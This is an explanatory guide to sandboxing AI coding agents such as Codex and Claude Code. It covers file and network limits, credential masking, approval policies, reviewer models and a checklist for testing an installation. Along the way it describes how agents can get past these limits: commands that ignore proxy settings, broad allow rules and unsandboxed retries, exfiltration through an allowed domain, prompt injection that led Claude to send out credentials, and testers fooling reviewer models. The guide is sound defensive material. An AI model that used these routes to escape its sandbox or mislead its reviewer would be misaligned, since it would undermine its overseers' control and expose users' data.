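AppContainer gives an application a strong boundary, but the application's access needs must be known in advance. An agent might run Git, then Python, then a build tool nobody had planned for. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, can run all of these, but it would have kept Codex away from the developer's real project and tools. It is also missing from Windows Home.

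The third tool, Mandatory Integrity Control, labels programs and files with a trust level, and a low-integrity program can't write to files with a higher label. OpenAI could have run Codex at low integrity and given the workspace a matching label, but then any other low-integrity program on the computer could have written there too. Gemini CLI's Windows sandbox uses this mechanism, so Wiesen's objection seems to apply to it. Google also warns that the labels remain after the session ends.

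OpenAI's first prototype enforced its file limits properly by using a Windows restricted token. A token records a process's identity and privileges, and a restricted token adds a second check to every write. The developer's account must have permission, and so must at least one identity on the token's own list. OpenAI created an identity for the sandbox and gave it write access to the workspace, but not to `.git`, `.codex` or `.agents`. The list also had to include `Everyone`, the Windows group for all users, which may be why Codex now warns about folders that `Everyone` can write to.

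The prototype's network limits were advisory. OpenAI wanted the sandbox to work without administrator rights, which ruled out Windows Firewall, so it changed the environment that programs started in. It set the proxy variables to an address that didn't work and put fake `ssh` and `scp` commands ahead of the real ones. Ordinary tools followed these settings and failed to connect, as intended. But a program could ignore the variables and open a connection itself, and some harmless programs would have done so because of how they were written.

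Claude Code also sets proxy variables, but on macOS and Linux the operating system blocks connections that bypass the proxy. On Windows, OpenAI relied on the variables alone.

A firewall could block network access, but OpenAI couldn't write a rule that matched only the sandboxed commands. Windows Firewall can't match the extra identity in a restricted token. A rule for `codex.exe` wouldn't cover the Python process it started, and a rule for `python.exe` would also block the developer's own Python programs. A rule for the developer's account would block every program the developer ran.

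OpenAI therefore dropped the goal of avoiding administrator rights and had Codex create two more user accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. Commands that shouldn't have network access run under the first, and a firewall rule blocks all outbound connections from that account. The block works even if a program ignores the proxy variables, because Windows checks which account the program runs under. This makes the sandbox more complicated, with an administrator prompt during setup and a separate helper program to start commands under the new accounts.

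On company computers that don't allow this setup, Codex falls back to an `unelevated` sandbox, which again controls the network through environment settings. OpenAI's *Windows* describes this mode as weaker but still useful, and recommends `elevated` wherever it works. An administrator should check which mode each computer is using. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so its users need WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows.

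Windows may eventually enforce more of these limits itself. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, which let developers set file and network limits that Windows enforces. GitHub's Copilot CLI has adopted them, and Wiesen said OpenAI was exploring their use with Codex.

### What an allowed domain lets through

Data has left Claude Cowork through `api.anthropic.com`, a domain on its approved list that it can't work without. The proxy checked the destination correctly, but allowing the domain also allowed functions Cowork didn't need, including uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, and concluded that each entry was better understood as a "capability grant".

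Before allowing a domain, a user should consider what anyone with an account there could do. A package registry accepts uploads as well as downloads. GitHub hosts other people's repositories alongside the developer's, and Anthropic's *Sandboxing* lists it as an example of a domain broad enough to leak data through.

Limiting the functions requires a proxy that can interpret the requests. Anthropic fixed Cowork with one that passes requests to its API only if they carry the session's own token. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic's git proxy can similarly check that the agent pushes only to the configured branch. Such checks have to be designed for each service, which takes more work than adding a domain to an allowlist. For a small project, it may be easier to leave GitHub off the allowlist and have the developer push the changes.

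### Keeping credentials from commands

Credentials can be in files or in environment variables, and restricting access to one doesn't protect credentials in the other. Claude Code's sandboxed commands inherit its environment variables by default, including any secrets. The build script could have read an access token from those variables even with `~/.aws` blocked.

The simplest way to protect a credential file is to deny reads of it. This suits credentials that the agent's commands never need, such as production keys on a laptop used for testing. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to deny, so the user has to specify them all.

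A `deny` entry for an environment variable in Claude Code's `credentials` setting removes that variable before each sandboxed command starts. `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` strips credentials from the environment of every process Claude Code starts, sandboxed or not. With either setting, a command that needs a removed credential will fail.

Masking lets a command log in with a secret it can't read. The command gets a placeholder, as with Codex Cloud's network secrets, and Claude Code's proxy replaces it with the real value. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which requires the experimental `network.tlsTerminate` setting. Without that setting, the server receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the secret isn't exposed.

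The user can set `injectHosts` to list the hosts that should receive each secret. Without this list, the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to any allowed domain, so an npm token could go to a server unrelated to npm. Claude Code ignores masking rules in a project's settings because such rules authorise the proxy to send out real credentials.

Masking also works for files, but only on Linux and WSL2, where commands read a copy containing the placeholder. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file instead. A user can mask just part of a file by supplying a pattern that finds the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux leaves the whole file readable by default, so Anthropic recommends changing `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny` if the pattern might miss a secret.

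Amazon credentials need an extra step because programs use them to sign each request. A signature made with a placeholder is useless, so the proxy signs the request again with the real keys. This works only if the user masks both the access key and its secret, and it doesn't work for some requests, such as streaming uploads.

The agent's own login also needs protection. In its internal setup, OpenAI keeps the logins for Codex and its MCP servers in the operating system's credential store instead of an ordinary file, which a command with broad read access might be able to open.

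## Handling exceptions and checking that the sandbox works

Sooner or later a task needs something the sandbox blocks. For example, an agent that adds a library to a JavaScript project has to run `npm install`, which needs to contact the package registry. Somebody must decide whether to loosen the sandbox's restrictions, run this one command outside the sandbox, or refuse to run it.

### Exceptions in Codex

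In Codex, the sandbox mode determines what a command can do, and a separate setting, the approval policy, determines when Codex must stop and ask. The sandbox modes are `read-only`, `workspace-write` and `danger-full-access`, which removes the sandbox.

Under the usual policy, `on-request`, Codex runs routine commands inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. The `untrusted` policy also requires approval for everything except known-safe read operations. The `never` policy turns off the prompts but leaves the sandbox on. Combined with `workspace-write`, it is stricter than `on-request` because nobody can grant an exception mid-task. For example, `npm install` would fail, and Codex would have to continue without the library. The `--yolo` option removes both the prompts and the sandbox.

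A user can approve a request once or for the rest of the session. For needs that recur, OpenAI recommends rules that allow, forbid or require a prompt for commands with a given beginning. This one comes from the company's internal setup:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
    decision = "allow",
)
```

A rule can let Codex look at GitHub pull requests outside the sandbox without asking. A rule for `python` would let it run any Python program outside the sandbox, including one it has just written. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had such a rule. One person had always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts a second Codex with no sandbox.

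Administrators can set requirements that users can't override. OpenAI restricts its own staff with `allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]`, which rules out full access. Individual commands can still leave the sandbox through an approval or a rule, so an administrator who wants to prevent that has to restrict approvals and rules too.

### Exceptions in Claude Code

As of December 2026, Claude Code users have to turn on both the sandbox and auto-allow mode to reduce approval prompts. Claude Code then runs sandboxed commands without asking, because the sandbox limits the damage they can do. Some commands still go through the ordinary approval process, such as deletions of critical directories and anything the user has marked as needing approval. So does `FOO=bar npm test`, because a variable set in front of a command can change which program runs.

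Claude Code can run commands outside the sandbox in two ways. The first is `excludedCommands`, a list of patterns that the user writes in advance. Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, so a user might add `docker compose *`. Claude Code checks the whole command line against these patterns, so `npm ci && docker compose build` stays sandboxed unless another pattern covers `npm ci`.

An excluded command has the user's full access. Anthropic warns that Claude could edit a Docker Compose file inside the sandbox and then have Docker act on it outside. If a command needs only one more directory or host, it is safer to allow that directory or host and keep the command sandboxed.

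The second way is the unsandboxed retry. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it again without one, and the permission mode decides who answers:

| Permission mode | Who approves the retry |
|---|---|
| Manual or `acceptEdits` | The user, in a prompt marked "unsandboxed" |
| `auto` | A separate classifier model |
| `dontAsk` | Nobody, and Claude Code refuses it |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nobody, and the command runs |

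Somebody who adds the allow rule `Bash(curl *)` to avoid repeated prompts also approves every unsandboxed retry of `curl`. An ask rule for `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)` takes precedence over the allow rule and brings back the prompt for those retries.

An administrator can turn retries off for everyone with these managed settings:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
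    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

With this configuration, Claude Code also ignores repository settings that would loosen the sandbox. Developers can still add excluded commands and writable directories in their own settings. Administrators can reserve control over network domains and exceptions to read limits, but not over these two lists. An organisation that can't accept exceptions chosen by developers should probably run Claude Code in a container or virtual machine that the developers don't configure.

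### Letting a model approve

Both products can send approval requests to a second model instead of the user. Codex calls this Auto-review. The main agent stays in the same sandbox, and when it asks to act outside it, a separate Codex agent receives the request with a compact transcript of the session. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer doesn't see the main agent's hidden reasoning. It either approves the action or returns a reason for refusing. After a refusal, Codex tells the main agent to find a safer approach, without working around the refusal, or to ask the user.

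Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. If the review session fails or times out, the action doesn't run. The user can ask to retry a refused action once, but the reviewer checks it again.

In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found another way to proceed in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720.

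These figures measure convenience. To test safety, Trębacz and colleagues used partly synthetic tests, because OpenAI's ordinary traffic contains few dangerous requests. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the cases in which an agent went too far in pursuing its task. It refused 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses weren't serious. Human and automated testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands, and the team doesn't expect a system of this kind ever to give firm guarantees.

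Claude Code's equivalent is auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions. If a sandboxed command needs to reach a new host, Claude names the host along with the command, and approval lets only that command reach the host. The similarly named auto-allow relies on the operating system's limits instead of a model's judgement.

Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run and blocks about 0.4% of benign commands. Its miss rate of about 17% isn't comparable with OpenAI's because the companies used different test cases. Anthropic wants a sandbox as well because it expects any defence based on probabilities to miss something. In its documentation, Anthropic calls the classifier a control on individual actions and "not an isolation boundary". When the classifier makes a mistake, a sandbox can still limit what the command reaches.

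Many users may not have the sandbox as a second layer. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default, so a new Claude Code user normally has a model reviewing actions but no sandbox. A new Codex user starts with a sandbox and reviews exceptions personally.

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials. A reviewing model would struggle to catch this sort of case because the request came from the user. Anthropic believes a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. Auto-review has a similar weakness because it gives weight to the user's authorisation, though its policy prohibits the most dangerous actions even when the user has authorised them.

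File or network limits would have blocked the upload no matter who asked for it, unless someone lifted them. An employee who trusted the pasted prompt might well have approved a retry outside the sandbox, which is a good reason to disable such retries where credentials matter.

### What runs outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, including those from subagents, the helper agents that a session starts. Besides the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers mentioned earlier, Anthropic lists several things that it doesn't cover:

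- **Built-in web tools**, such as WebFetch, follow permission rules instead, as the file tools do.
- **Various helper programs** that Claude Code starts run with the user's full access.
- **Mods**, which are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code, can reach files and the network directly.
- **Commands the user types** at Claude Code's `!` prompt run unsandboxed in most sessions.

Claude Code can also control applications on the user's screen, and it does this on the real desktop.

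The configuration given earlier uses `denyRead` to protect `~/.aws`. This blocks commands such as `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, but Claude could still open the file with its Read tool, which the sandbox doesn't cover. A permission rule that denies Read for the same path blocks both, because Claude Code adds such rules to the sandbox's limits. Similarly, `allowedDomains` doesn't restrict WebFetch.

Codex has similar gaps but different controls. It asks for approval before editing files outside the workspace. Web search has its own setting, and by default it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. Connected apps and MCP tools can act on outside services. Codex always requires approval for a call that the tool labels as destructive, but a badly written or malicious tool could omit the label. An MCP server's own process may also run outside a sandbox unless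 the user starts it through `codex sandbox`.

### When part of the sandbox is missing

If bubblewrap isn't installed or the platform has no sandbox, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default. Turning off unsandboxed retries doesn't prevent this fallback, because that setting applies only while the sandbox is running. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` does, by making Claude Code exit at startup. On native Windows, this means Claude Code can't start, so an administrator whose users run different operating systems has to move the Windows users to WSL2 or a container, or exempt them from the setting.

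On Linux, Claude Code's seccomp filter is optional and easy to overlook. Without it, the sandbox doesn't block Unix sockets, which programs use to send commands to Docker. On WSL2, a sandboxed command could also use such a socket to start Windows programs outside the sandbox. The `/sandbox` panel shows whether the filter is missing.

In Codex, `allowed_sandbox_modes` limits which sandbox modes a user may select. It doesn't ensure that bubblewrap can create a sandbox on a given computer, particularly inside a container, so administrators should test each type of machine they support.

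### Failures in trusted parts

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code read or ran a project's contents, such as its settings, before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement first.

According to reports from July 2026, a file written inside the sandbox can also do harm outside it, because trusted programs there may act on the file. The general fix is to treat such files as untrusted and to stop sandboxed commands from writing files that outside programs load automatically.

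The kernel's limits could work perfectly and still not prevent either problem, because the first arose before any sandboxed command ran and a program with full access caused the second.

### Checking an installation

No published test appears to compare how often attacks on these products succeed with the sandbox on and off. The detection rates from OpenAI and Anthropic are for models that review actions, not for the sandbox. Users can at least check that the limits are in force by running harmless commands in a project outside any directory with special access.

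1. **Confirm that the sandbox is active.** In Claude Code, run `/sandbox` and look at the mode, the dependencies and the final settings. In Codex, check the selected permission mode and use `/status` to list the workspace directories. This shows what the product intends to enforce, so the next two steps are still necessary.

2. **Try a write outside the workspace.** Ask the agent to run `touch ~/sandbox-probe`, which creates an empty file in the home directory. Don't type it at Claude Code's `!` prompt, where it would usually run unsandboxed. Use Manual mode in Claude Code and decline any retry. Start Codex with `--ask-for-approval never`, so that no reviewer can let the command out. An error such as "Operation not permitted" or "Read-only file system" shows that the write limit works, provided the same command succeeds in an ordinary terminal. If the agent creates the file, either the sandbox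 is off, the home directory is writable, or a rule has let the command out. Delete the file afterwards.

3. **Try a host that isn't on the list.** Ask the agent to run `curl -I https://example.com`. Codex should fail to connect under its default settings. Claude Code in Manual mode should ask about the host, and the prompt itself shows that the proxy caught the connection. If the request succeeds without a prompt, look for an earlier approval of that host before concluding that the sandbox is off. Under Gemini CLI's default Seatbelt profile, success is normal.

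Then decline the host and repeat the request with `curl --noproxy '*' -I https://example.com`, which ignores the proxy settings. It should fail as well. If it connects, the network limit only applies to programs that use those settings, as in Codex's weaker Windows mode.

4. **Review the exceptions.** In Claude Code, read through `excludedCommands`, the allow rules, the extra writable directories and the approved domains. Choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" at a network prompt saves a permanent rule, so the list may contain hosts that nobody remembers adding. In Codex, look at the command rules, `writable_roots` and the network settings. Codex keeps Auto-review transcripts in `~/.codex/sessions`, and organisations can export logs of approvals and blocked connections. If the same harmless request keeps appearing there, OpenAI recommends a narrow change to the sandbox, such as one more writable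 directory or a rule for `cargo test`. For a broad rule, such as one covering all of `python` or `curl`, the first two tests can pass while the agent still has an easy way out.
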